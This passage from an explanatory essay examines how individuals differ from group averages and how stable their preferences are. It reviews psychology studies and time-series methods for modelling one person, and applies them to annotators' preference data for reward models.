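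Even so, a standard deviation of 0.2 is large relative to the average correlation. After removing carry-over, the correlation between fear and avoidance averages 0.19, and the remaining standard deviation is also 0.19. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, about one person in six tends to avoid things less when more afraid. Fisher and colleagues note that standard treatments for phobias get people to face what they fear, on the assumption that less avoidance leads to less fear. They think it is important to test whether people whose fear and avoidance are unrelated respond to such treatment.

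People can differ widely even when the averages agree. In the third dataset, positive and negative feelings are almost uncorrelated both across people and, on average, within them. But about a third of the participants probably have true correlations below −0.14 or above 0.22. Many of them differ from an average that is correct for the group, as did the earlier pair of people with opposite tastes and a pooled gap of zero.

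Individuals also differ from their group in how their answers to many questions vary together. Factor analysis groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. Across people, personality questionnaires typically produce five such groups, or factors, known as the Big Five. Molenaar and Campbell analysed each person's repeated answers separately, as Lundh (2023) reports in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*. They found two, three or four factors, depending on the person, and people also differed in which questions belonged to which factor.

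The Big Five can still describe how someone compares with others when that person's own data have fewer than five factors. Conscientiousness, for example, can't appear as a factor in the data of someone who is equally conscientious every day. But having fewer than five factors does mean that the traits aren't five separate dimensions along which everyone varies from day to day.

### Claims that most participants don't fit

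Readers of psychology papers tend to assume that a claim about "people" is true of most people. In *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) showed typical claims from published experiments to 588 laypeople and 244 researchers. Between 73% and 88%, depending on the group and the claim, thought the claim described most of the study's participants.

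McManus and colleagues then reanalysed data from ten papers on moral and social judgment, published between 2016 and 2021, and counted the participants whose own answers fitted each claim. The shares ran from 3% to 50%, with most between 20% and 40%. In one of the papers, which was their own, participants on average thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a cousin. But they thought worse of someone who helped a stranger *instead of* a cousin than of someone who did the reverse. Only 31% of participants in one experiment and 29% in another showed both patterns. This was still the most common combination of answers, and the next most common was at about 13%.

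McManus and colleagues were looking for examples of the problem, so these figures don't show how often published claims fail in this way. The 3% case was also a strict test. The claim was that helping someone distant seems less acceptable the closer the helper is to the person left without help. To match it, a participant had to rate several degrees of closeness in exactly the right order, with no ties. McManus and colleagues add that the group results didn't fully support this claim either.

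Most of the claims also combine several comparisons. If 70% of people fit each of three comparisons, and the three are independent, only 34% fit all three. Chance will also make some participants fail to fit a comparison, particularly if they gave only one rating per condition. McManus and colleagues report that their four further experiments rule out several explanations based on noise in the method.

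They also simulated data in which a claim supported by the group's averages fits nobody. This can happen with only two people. If one scores responses A, B and C at 10, 4 and 5, and the other scores them at 5, 6 and 1, the averages are 7.5, 5 and 3, so the group's order is A, B, C. The first person's order is A, C, B and the second's is B, A, C. Each agrees with the group about two of the three pairs, but neither ranks all three responses in the group's order.

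McManus and colleagues adopted their counting method from Speelman and McGann, who show how little we can infer about individuals from a significant average. Speelman and McGann invented test scores for 50 people who improve by 57.36 points on average. Everybody improves in one version, but in another with the same average, six people get worse and the average improvement is still highly significant.

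### Averages of within-person effects

Following each person over time doesn't solve the problem if researchers then average the results. Mistry and colleagues, whose study of reversals in brain activity came up earlier, had children press a button to show which way an arrow pointed. On 60 of 360 trials, a signal told them not to press. The time a child needs to stop can't be observed directly, so the researchers used a model of the task to estimate it for each trial.

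Children who were generally faster at stopping had more activity in many brain areas when they stopped successfully. Within a child, however, frontal and parietal areas tended to be more active on the slower trials. The relationships across children and within a child also had opposite signs in several areas when the researchers used ordinary reaction times, which don't depend on the model.

The researchers then divided the children by how they adapted to the task. As the time since the last stop signal increased, 1,936 children grew more likely to expect another, while the other 2,487 grew less likely to. In half of the brain networks, the within-person relation between stopping time and activity had opposite signs in these two groups. The result for all 4,423 children was therefore sometimes wrong about a large part of the sample, even though it came from within-person data.

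The effects were also small compared with the differences between children. In one network, the average effect among the 2,487 children was about 0.3 standard deviations above zero. If individual effects follow a normal distribution, 38% of the children would have an estimated effect in the opposite direction. Some of this variation is surely noise, since each estimate comes from one child's brain scan. But a reward model that averaged everyone's within-person preferences could likewise be wrong about many people.

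### From moods to texts

None of these studies asked people to choose between two texts, so they don't measure how much annotators differ. Many participants in the mood datasets had psychiatric diagnoses, and their moods depended on events that nobody else in the study shared. Annotators respond to the text in front of them and may largely agree about which answer is clearer or more accurate, so we might expect them to differ less than the people in these datasets, at least on questions of quality.

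The gap between 0.75 and 0.47 is probably mainly because some people have more of both symptoms than others. The equivalent in preference data would be a rater who scores everything high, a tendency that pairwise comparisons cancel. The remaining spread of about 0.2 is more relevant because it measures how the relationship between two things varies from person to person, and comparisons don't remove that variation.

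The judgments that McManus and colleagues reanalysed are closer to an annotator's work, since many are responses to short written scenarios. They suggest that a pooled model could correctly predict most people's preferences on most pairs and still give a ranking that few people share. But psychologists often design such scenarios to reveal subtle effects, while many pairs of chatbot responses differ in obvious ways.

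Short series would also exaggerate the spread among annotators. Suppose a researcher calculated the correlation between two features across each PRISM participant's 19 or so comparisons. If the true correlations were all zero, sampling error alone would produce a spread of 0.24, which is larger than the spread that remains in any of the mood data. If the true correlations had a spread of 0.2 around zero, the researcher would see a spread of about 0.31, and more than half of the variance would be noise.

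## Methods for modelling one person over time

Psychologists can describe one person without relying on anyone else's data by measuring that person many times and modelling how each measurement depends on earlier ones. Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues explain in *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* (2020) that the statistical power of such a study depends on the number of measurement occasions, not the number of people, so one participant can be enough for conclusions about that participant, though not about the population. Anything that stays constant, such as the person's sex, can't distort the relationships in their data.

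Zuidersma and colleagues trace the dominance of group averages to early twentieth-century statisticians who wanted to improve species and plant varieties. A lettuce farmer cares about the yield of the whole field rather than any one lettuce. A developer who ships one assistant to everyone is in much the same position, unlike one who wants to suit each user.

### Several prompts a day

Most of the data come from experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people to answer a few short questions during daily life. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* describes the method as taking many short measures over a week, a fortnight or a month. Psychologists call the results intensive longitudinal data, and *Measurement Error and Person Specific Reliability in Multilevel Autoregressive Modeling* puts the minimum at around 20 measurements per person.

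Leenaerts, Soyster and colleagues (2024), in *Person-specific and pooled prediction models for binge eating*, followed 120 Belgian patients with bulimia, alcohol use disorder or both for a year. The patients received eight prompts a day on Thursdays, Fridays and Saturdays in seven three-week rounds, with five weeks off between rounds. Each patient could receive up to 504 prompts, at 20 cents per answer. About a third of the patients dropped out, and response rates ranged from 51% to 63%, depending on the diagnosis.

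Researchers also have to choose how far apart to take measurements. Hamaker and Schuurman note that a process can look stationary at one time span or spacing but not at another. A person's mood might have no trend over a month but follow a clear rhythm within each day.

### Factor analysis of one person's occasions

In ordinary factor analysis, each row of data is a person. In P-technique, which Raymond Cattell developed, each row is an occasion and all the rows come from the same person. *Extending reliability to intensive longitudinal data with the Kalman filter* writes the model as

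y(t) = a + L·f(t) + e(t).

Here y(t) contains the person's answers on occasion t, a contains a constant for each question, and f(t) contains a few hidden factors. The loadings L set how strongly each answer depends on each factor, and e(t) is the part of the answers that the constants and factors don't explain. If Ana's ratings of "tense" and "worried" rise and fall together while "cheerful" varies separately, her answers need two factors. Ben's might need only one, because Ben is never cheerful when tense.

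*Applying P-Technique Factor Analysis to Explore Person-Specific Models of Readiness-to-Exercise* found that the questions that explained most of the variation differed from one person to another, and that individuals' factors differed from those from a standard analysis across people.

P-technique assumes occasions are independent, so shuffling their order wouldn't change its results, just as shuffling annotators' names doesn't change a pooled reward model. But someone who is tense at noon is probably still rather tense at two o'clock, and P-technique makes no use of that.

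### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model predicts each measurement from the previous one. The simplest version, AR(1), is

y(t) = α + φ·y(t−1) + ε(t),

where φ lies between −1 and 1 and ε(t) is random error. Psychologists read φ as inertia. Suppose Ana's worry has α = 20 and φ = 0.5, which makes the long-run average 20/(1 − 0.5) = 40. If Ana's worry is at 60 now, the model predicts 50 at the next prompt and 45 at the one after that. With φ = 0, the current value would be no help in predicting the next.

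A vector autoregressive model, VAR(1), predicts each variable from the previous values of all of them:

y(t) = c + Φ·y(t−1) + ε(t).

Now y is a list of variables and Φ is a table of coefficients. For worry and tiredness, Φ has four coefficients, which give the effect of each variable on its own next value and on the other's. With six variables it has 36, while six separate AR models have six in total.

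Seizer, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) fitted such models in *Emotional states predict cellular immune system activity*. Three healthy women collected all their urine for about two months, in 12-hour batches, and filled in a questionnaire about their emotions each morning and evening. The researchers measured neopterin, a substance that certain immune cells release when activated, which gave 112 to 126 measurements per woman. They analysed each woman's data separately. They tested whether each series was stationary, chose how many past values to include in the model, and checked its errors for remaining patterns.

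They then tested whether past emotions improved predictions of neopterin based on its own past levels, which economists call Granger causality. Only extraversion did for one woman (p = 0.04), while several emotional states did for another, including anxiety, extraversion and performance-related activity. The first result is weak evidence, since testing six unrelated emotions at the 5% level gives a 26% chance of at least one false positive. The women's results agreed better in the full VAR models, where increases in anxiety and extraversion were followed by higher neopterin in all three women.

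### Hidden states

Ratings measure feelings imperfectly, and this measurement error makes people seem less consistent over time than they are. If a third of the variance in Ana's worry ratings is error, her successive ratings correlate at only 0.4 when the true φ is 0.6.

Dynamic factor models let the hidden factors of P-technique follow an autoregression. They are a type of state-space model, which has two equations. One describes how a hidden state changes from one occasion to the next, and the other describes how the state produces the measurements. The standard way to estimate the state is the Kalman filter, which predicts the next state, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and corrects the estimate. The correction is larger when the state was uncertain and smaller when the measurement is noisy.

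In their study of self-ratings, Adolf and colleagues used the Kalman filter to fit a separate model to each person's data. They required the models to have the same general form but estimated each person's parameters independently. They treated answers on a seven-point scale as continuous numbers. A choice between two responses has only two outcomes, so preference data would need a different measurement equation.

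### Borrowing from other people

Dynamic structural equation models combine hidden factors, autoregression and data from many people. *Using Dynamic Structural Equation Modeling to Examine Between- and Within-Persons Factor Structure* applies one to a symptom questionnaire for people in psychotherapy. In this model, each answer is the sum of the person's own average and a deviation on that occasion, with separate loadings for differences between people and for changes within them. Each person also has their own carry-over from one occasion to the next and their own amount of random fluctuation. The model estimates these together as draws from a distribution across people, so each person's estimates depend partly on everyone else's data.

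Group iterative multiple model estimation (GIMME) builds a network of directed paths between variables, some within the same occasion and some from one occasion to the next. In *Bridging the Nomothetic and Idiographic Approaches to the Analysis of Clinical Data*, Beltz, Wright and colleagues present it as a compromise between group analyses, which assume that people are alike, and person-specific analyses, which critics find unwieldy.

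*100 days of Adolescence*, which used a variant of GIMME on daily reports from adolescents, describes the steps:

- The search starts from an empty network.
- It adds a path for everybody if the path would significantly improve the fit for at least 75% of people, and repeats this until no path qualifies.
- If a person's network still fits badly, it adds paths for that person alone.
- After each stage, it removes paths that no longer meet the criteria.

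The 75% rule depends on whether a path can be detected in each person's data, so it is sensitive to the length of each series. If a path exists in everyone but each person's data have only a 60% chance of revealing it, the path will usually miss the threshold. GIMME will then add it for some people and not for others, which makes the group look more varied than it is. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill*, which used GIMME on brain scans, notes that the significance test becomes stricter as the number of participants grows, which makes a path harder to detect in any one person. Conversely, if a path is detected in 80% of people, GIMME also adds it to the models of the other 20%.

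### Does a multilevel model describe a person?

A multilevel model, such as the dynamic structural equation model, expresses a person's parameter as the group's average plus a deviation. Critics object that this describes how a person differs from the group rather than the person's own process. *Robustness, Generalizability, and Heterogeneity of Dynamic Networks of Psychopathology* argues that multilevel vector autoregressive (VAR) models rely heavily on group parameters and so don't really describe the individual.

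The objection fails as a point about notation. If the average carry-over is 0.3 and Ana's deviation is +0.4, her carry-over is 0.7 however it is written.

A multilevel model pulls each person's estimate towards the group's average, most strongly for people with little data. *Precision Assessment of Real-World Associations Between Stress and Sleep Duration* compared separate models for each person with a multilevel model. Both approaches gave nearly identical results for a strong relationship that varied little between people. For weaker and more variable relationships, the multilevel estimates were closer to zero. This difference isn't necessarily an error, because separate estimates from short series are more spread out than the true values.

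Sahdra, Ciarrochi and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the applicability of idionomic statistics in longitudinal studies*, argue that multilevel models understate how much people differ. They measured how far 425 people acted on their values and how they felt, with 6,456 measurements in total, or about 15 per person. They fitted a separate time-series model to each person and combined the results using meta-analysis, which allows for the error in each estimate. On average, people felt better when they acted on their values, but the researchers identified a subgroup, the "Stoics", who did not. A multilevel model that assumes a single bell curve of effects could hide such a subgroup. But 15 measurements per person are very few for sorting people into types, and Sahdra and colleagues cite simulations in which it took about 100 to estimate an individual's network reliably.

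Multilevel models usually give everyone the same structure, but some people's moods might depend only on the previous occasion, while others' depend on the last three. Liu (2017), in *Person‐specific versus multilevel autoregressive models*, simulated both situations. The multilevel model was generally more accurate, even about individuals, when it included enough past occasions for everyone in the sample. When it included too few, fitting a separate model to each person was preferable, provided each person had at least 50 measurements. So a multilevel model can describe a person's own process if its structure allows for it. With far fewer than 50 measurements per person, a separate model may be worse even when the multilevel one has the wrong structure.

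### An annotator whose preferences drift

These methods can be adapted to preference data by treating an annotator's weights as the hidden state and their choices as the measurements. If x(t) lists how responses A and B differ on each feature in comparison t, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(A chosen at time t) = σ( w(t) · x(t) ), with w(t) = m + f(w(t−1) − m) + error.

The vector m contains the person's long-run weights, and f sets how much of any departure from them carries over to the next occasion. If f is 0, each occasion's weights are a fresh draw around m. If f is 1, the weights follow a random walk, with no tendency to return to m. If there is no error and the weights start at m, the model is an ordinary person-specific Bradley–Terry model.

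Suppose length is the only feature, all pairs differ by 100 words, and Ana's long-run weight is −0.5, at which Ana picks the longer answer 38% of the time. Suppose also that f, the share of any deviation from the long-run weight that remains the next day, is 0.8, and that the daily error has a standard deviation of 0.3. If Ana's weight is +0.5 today, the expected weight is −0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.3 tomorrow and 0.14 the day after. The chance of picking the longer answer falls from 62% to about 57% and then 53%. Over many days, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.3/√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.5 around −0.5, so Ana favours longer answers on about one day in six.

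Each choice gives little information about the current weight. Suppose the estimate is −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Ana picks the longer answer. An approximate version of the Kalman filter moves the estimate to about −0.35 but lowers the standard deviation only to 0.49. Twenty comparisons on the same day would reduce it to about 0.34.

A developer wouldn't notice the drift from Ana's overall record, because she would pick the longer answer about 38% of the time with or without it. The evidence of drift is that choices made close together agree slightly more often than choices made weeks apart. With one comparison a day, the correlation between neighbouring days is only about 0.04, which would take about 2,200 days to reach twice its standard error. With 20 comparisons a day, the correlation between neighbouring days' shares of longer answers chosen is about 0.42, and about three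 weeks would be enough.

The model assumes that m and f never change. If Ana changes their mind permanently, the model will keep predicting a return to the old preferences. *An investigation into in‐sample and out‐of‐sample model selection for nonstationary autoregressive models* covers alternatives to the drift equation, including a steady trend and a hidden Markov model, in which a person switches between a few distinct states.

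### Sixty occasions can be worth twenty

When measurements depend on earlier ones, each new measurement partly repeats what the last one revealed. For an AR(1) process, the variance of the average of n measurements is larger than it would be for independent ones by a factor of about

1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

With φ = 0.5 the factor is 3, so 60 occasions give about as precise an average as 20 independent ones. With φ = 0.8 the factor is 9, and the 60 occasions are equivalent to about seven independent ones. This loss of precision applies to estimating an average. Estimating φ itself requires measurements close enough together to detect the dependence.

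For Ana, the timing of comparisons therefore matters as much as their number. Sixty comparisons made one a day would be worth about 43 independent ones for estimating how often Ana picks the longer answer in the long run. Sixty made in one day would be worth about 14, because they would mostly measure how Ana felt that day. Annotators who do all their work in one or two sittings supply data more like the one-day set.

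### Pooled and person-specific predictions

Psychologists have compared pooled and person-specific models on data the models hadn't seen, and the pooled models have often done at least as well. In a study of drinking that Soyster and Ashlock published with Aaron Fisher, college students answered eight surveys a day for 15 days. The researchers used 40 variables to predict each student's drinking, craving and wanting to drink about two hours ahead. They used the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients and drops unhelpful variables.

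Leenaerts and colleagues used the same technique with up to 110 variables. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen occasion with the behaviour than to one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Study and outcome | Measure | Person-specific | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyster and Ashlock: drinking | Accuracy | 76% | 78% |
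| Soyster and Ashlock: craving alcohol | Share of variance explained | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Soyster and Ashlock: wanting to drink | Share of variance explained | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Leenaerts and colleagues: binge eating | Median AUC | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Leenaerts and colleagues: alcohol use | Median AUC | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Leenaerts and colleagues: binge drinking | Median AUC | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The differences in the student study weren't statistically significant, and the sample was small (33 participants, according to *Leveraging Machine Learning to Advance Alcohol Research*). Soyster and Ashlock still favour person-specific models in the clinic, because a therapist can build one for a client without anyone else's data. Accuracy is also a crude measure for rare behaviour. In the Belgian study, patients typically drank in 14% of the reporting periods, so a model that always predicted "no drinking" would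 be useless despite being right about 86% of the time.

The medians in the Belgian comparison describe different sets of people, so they are harder to compare than they appear in the table. A person-specific model needed at least five episodes of the behaviour, so the researchers could fit one for binge drinking to only 13 of 70 patients. They evaluated the pooled model on 49. This gap in coverage is a point in favour of pooling, since most patients couldn't have a model of their own binge drinking even after answering about 240 prompts each on average.

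The pooled models also used more information about individuals than a pooled reward model does. Leenaerts and colleagues expressed each patient's answers as deviations from that patient's average, scaled by the patient's spread. A pairwise comparison likewise removes a rater's baseline, but it doesn't adjust for how strongly the rater reacts.

By contrast, *Emotion Dynamics As Predictors of Drinking Behavior*, a conference poster by Ashlock, Soyster and Fisher (2021), reports that person-specific models predicted drinking more accurately than pooled ones when the predictors were people's emotions and how these changed. The abstract gives no figures, so this is weak evidence. The result would make sense, though, if people drink in response to different emotions but are more alike in how craving leads to drinking.

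### Simple models of one person often predict better

Even among person-specific models, extra detail can make predictions worse. *VAR(1) based models do not always outpredict AR(1) models* (Bulteel et al., 2018) compared the two kinds of model on three psychological datasets with 175 people in total. The average number of measurements per person ranged from 41 to 70 across the datasets. Although moods surely affect one another, the VAR models never predicted new data better than the AR models, which ignore such effects. The AR models did better when each person was modelled separately, and the two were about equal when the models were multilevel.

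Dablander, Ryan and Haslbeck (2020), in *Choosing between AR(1) and VAR(1) Models in Typical Psychological Applications*, simulated 7,400 different people with six variables each, all following a VAR process. The AR model was therefore wrong for everyone, yet its estimates were closer to the true parameters when a person had few measurements. The median number of measurements at which the VAR estimates became more accurate was 89. This number varied greatly between people and was lower for those whose variables affected each other strongly. The VAR model didn't necessarily begin to predict better at the same number, so a developer can't assume that the model with the best predictions has the most accurate weights.

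*A systematic study into the factors that affect the predictive accuracy* of multilevel VAR models (2022) found in simulations that sharing information across people prevents overfitting, or fitting noise. Multilevel models with individual deviations predicted better than models fitted separately to each person when the sample contained groups of people with similar dynamics. Another remedy is to estimate fewer parameters. *Improved Insight into and Prediction of Network Dynamics* reduced one participant's variables to a few components before fitting the VAR model. This predicted better than a method that kept all the variables and set some coefficients to zero.

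None of these results shows that people are alike, since a pooled model can also predict better when each person supplies little data. How researchers hold out test data also matters. Bulteel and colleagues found that holding out whole blocks of time generally works best, while Leenaerts and colleagues held out occasions at random, so each model had usually been trained on other occasions from the same week. Similarly, a reward model tested on random comparisons from an annotator's only session may seem to predict that person better than it would a month later.

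### The missing dataset

No published reward model appears to apply any of these time-series methods to individual annotators' comparisons. The personalised model in *PRISM-X* learned vectors for each user, but these stay fixed, so they can't reflect changes in that user's preferences.

Existing preference datasets would be poorly suited to modelling one person over time. A suitable dataset would record who made each comparison and when, and would spread each person's comparisons over many days. It would assign prompts at random, because if annotators chose their own, a change in topic could be mistaken for a change in preference. It would also include pairs that many annotators judge and pairs that the same annotator judges again later. A model fitted to it would need to use only a handful of features per person, perhaps taken from a pooled reward model, because nobody could estimate billions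 of weights that change over time.

If 100 annotators each made 20 comparisons a day for 30 days, the dataset would have 60,000 comparisons. PRISM has a similar number of rated responses, but from 15 times as many people. At the $1 to $10 per judgment that Lambert gives, the dataset would cost between $60,000 and $600,000.

Thirty days in a row might not be the best schedule. If Ana's preferences drifted as in the example, the 600 comparisons would estimate Ana's long-run taste only about as precisely as 66 independent ones, because a month contains few complete swings. Splitting the same 30 days into six blocks of five, several weeks apart, would raise that to about 125 without adding comparisons. But it would take most of a year, and a third of the Belgian patients didn't last that long.

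## Whether individuals have stable preferences to model

If a person answers the same question differently on different days, a model fit to that person alone has the same problem as one fit to a crowd that disagrees, because it averages over conflicting answers. Ghafouri and colleagues raise this objection and argue that developers should find out whether individual annotators have stable preferences before fitting reward models to them. How serious the objection is depends on why people's answers vary.

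### Four reasons for an inconsistent answer

Suppose Ana compares the same two responses several times and doesn't always pick the same one. She may have a steady preference but sometimes misread a response or misjudge a close call. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this kind of random error.

Ana may instead have no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same survey questions about several political issues at different times, their answers were only weakly correlated, as if many people had answered at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite later work suggesting that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that answers change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

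A third possibility is that Ana builds a view on the spot. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose one of two options but rate the other higher, or judge a treatment differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. Unlike a non-attitude, such an answer reflects things the person cares about, but the way the question is asked affects which of them count.

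Finally, Ana may really change their mind. Neither a single answer nor the overall share of As can distinguish these four cases. The sequences AAAABBBB and ABBABAAB both contain four As, but only the first looks like a change of mind. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to repeat the question, sometimes soon after the original, sometimes much later and sometimes in different words.

| Source of inconsistency | Same question, same day | Same question, weeks later | Reworded question, same day |
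|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Mostly the same answer | Mostly the same answer | Mostly the same answer |
| No view | The same about half the time | The same about half the time | The same about half the time |
| View built on the spot | Mostly the same answer | The same if the context is similar | Often different, in a predictable direction |
| Change of mind | Mostly the same answer | Different, and stays different | Mostly the same answer |

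Real data will be messier. People may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. Unless the interface allows ties, someone who finds two responses equally good also picks each half the time, which looks like having no view. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeated questions can't reveal differences in interpretation. Two annotators may each answer consistently even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean supportive.

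### How often people contradict themselves

Some of the best evidence comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 participants in the analysis, six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout varied so that people wouldn't recognise them. Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs that nearly everyone decided the same way, and 86% to 88% of the time on three contested pairs.

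Participants split almost evenly over one pair of patients, with Patient A receiving 53% of all choices. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work. If every participant had had the same 53% chance of choosing Patient A, each would have given their own more common answer about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 86%, so most of the disagreement came from differences between people, and each person's preference was much better defined than the group's.

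Participants changed their answers more often when the weights estimated for them gave the two patients similar scores. Random error would produce this pattern, because a small lapse can change a close decision.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with eight details per patient, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the organ. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient.

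These percentages measure how often people depart from their more common answer, so they understate how often two answers from the same person differ. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time gives different answers on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs of occasions. Someone who answered by coin toss would depart from their usual answer only about 34% of the time over six answers and 38% over ten, because the more frequent answer counts as the usual one.

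An average of 20% could mean that everyone chooses their preferred option about four times in five, or that just over half the participants choose at random and the rest always choose the same option. The objection that people have no stable preferences for a person-specific model to capture would apply to most people in the second case and to nobody in the first.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes in participants' answers aren't just noise, because they were more common when a participant found the decision hard, used more of the details or took longer. But the Bradley–Terry model also predicts more random reversals in close decisions, so the link with difficulty doesn't rule out noise. A better test would compare how often a participant's two answers differed within a session with how often answers differed between sessions. If they differed much more often between sessions,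 people's views or circumstances must have changed in the meantime. Keswani and colleagues don't report the two rates separately.

### Whether people's priorities change

The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session, then measured how often the models agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients, after allowing for chance. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. This is better evidence of real change in preferences, because errors that are independent from day to day would lower agreement equally at every gap. But the relationship is weak, and even participants who completed all five sessions did so over only a little more than eight days on average.

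Models fitted to so few choices also disagree when the person's preferences haven't changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured this with an invented chooser who always followed the same rule, favouring the patient who had waited longer, then the one with more dependents, and so on. Models fitted to this chooser's separate sessions agreed about 89% of the time. Models fitted to a real participant's separate sessions agreed 83% of the time, and models of different participants agreed 78% of the time. The models of different participants used all of each person's sessions, which probably raised their agreement, so the gap between 83% and 78% probably understates how much more alike one person's sessions are than two people's.

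Keswani and colleagues divided their participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on both kinds of stability.

| Participants | Answers to repeated cases | Models from different sessions | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | More stable | More stable | Started with simple models and relied more and more on the most important detail |
| 49 | More stable | Less stable | Did the same, but from a more complex start |
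| 55 | Less stable | More stable | Used many details throughout, with little change |
| 153 | Less stable | Less stable | Used the most details and changed their weights considerably |

A median split puts about half the participants in the unstable group no matter how steady everyone is, so the group sizes don't show how many people lack stable preferences. The changing weights in the last group are also hard to interpret, because the measure adds up squared changes between consecutive sessions. That total can only rise, and it would rise faster for people whose answers are noisy even if their priorities stayed the same.

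Participants who were unstable on both measures were the hardest to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate small neural network for each participant on 80% of that person's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate for the participants unstable on both measures was 16 percentage points higher than for those stable on both, and 11 points higher than for the two mixed groups. They also trained a pooled model, a version of the language model GPT-2, on half of everyone's choices. Its error rate for the participants unstable on both measures was 5 points higher than for those stable on both, and 8 points higher than for the mixed groups. The pooled model made more errors than the person-specific models in all four groups.

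Pooling may not have caused the extra errors. GPT-2 received the patients' details as text, while the person-specific networks received them as numbers. GPT-2 also learned from only half of each participant's choices, although it had everyone else's as well. Training the same network once on pooled data and separately on each person's data would isolate the effect of pooling.

Networks trained on the first session alone also became less accurate over time. The study's regression implies that, between the first ten comparisons after training and the 240th, the error rate rose by about 4 points for the group unstable on both measures and about 2 points for the group stable on both. But the unstable group's error rate was already about 11 points higher soon after training. These people seem hard to predict mostly because their answers were erratic or followed rules too complicated to learn from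 60 comparisons, and much less because they changed during the week.

### Contradictory ratings of chatbots

People also rate chatbot replies inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 near-identical pairs in PRISM, and 136 of them (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

They also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, but this figure appears to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs. PRISM has 8,011 opening prompts with up to four responses each, so it contains up to about 48,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt. The larger pool probably consists mostly of these pairs, and giving different scores to two different responses shows a preference rather than inconsistency.

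For 44 of the contradictions, the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or inattention and one as a real but unsettled preference. They relied largely on content, putting every contradiction about a greeting or similar small talk under non-attitudes because they saw no basis for a preference. One annotator gave ratings of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. These classifications are plausible guesses, but they aren't based on the patterns that would distinguish the causes, and the scheme has no category for a change of mind.

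In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared harm ratings for three pairs of differently worded prompts that they considered equivalent. Within these pairs, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the average rating was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other. This shift in the average suggests that the wording influenced people's judgments, unless the two requests weren't equivalent. Another pair asked about finding weaknesses in software. The averages were almost identical, at 48 and 49, but 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart. These differences went in both directions, so they could come from random error, annotators having no settled view, or wording effects that vary from person to person. Ratings of the same wording on two occasions would help to tell these apart.

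Their best-known figure, the 18.6% of harm labels that changed, relies on a measure that doesn't involve repeated questions. They used language models to sort the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others. The researchers then simulated majority votes by panels of five annotators on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the annotators with high ratios flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

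This ratio can penalise careful annotators. Suppose Ana rates four privacy prompts 10, 30, 70 and 90 because they range from harmless to serious, and would give the same ratings next month. Ben rates all four 90 without much thought. Ben's ratio is 0 and Ana's is much higher, so the filter would remove Ana. The result shows that small panels are sensitive to who is on them, but it does not show that people without real preferences had decided the original labels.

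The size of the effect is also unclear. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flip when only annotators with low ratios vote, and 11 flip when only those with high ratios do. The headline figure of 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts or the total of 28 out of about 150, so it may combine both tests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

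### Whether checking for preferences has to come first

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should establish that people's answers validly measure their preferences before combining those answers or fitting a model to each person.

One reply is that people can have a preference even if their choices vary. If an annotator picks A in 75% of contexts, a model can treat this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that such a model doesn't distinguish a weak preference from having no view, or from answers that depend on wording or response order.

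Annotators who have no view on a comparison weaken the preference in pooled data but don't reverse it. Suppose 70% of annotators pick response A over response B four times in five, and the other 30% choose at random. A still wins, with 71% of the choices instead of the 80% it would get if everyone were like the first group, and its lead in log-odds falls from 1.39 to 0.90. Missing views could still change the ranking of many responses if people lack views on some comparisons more often than on others.

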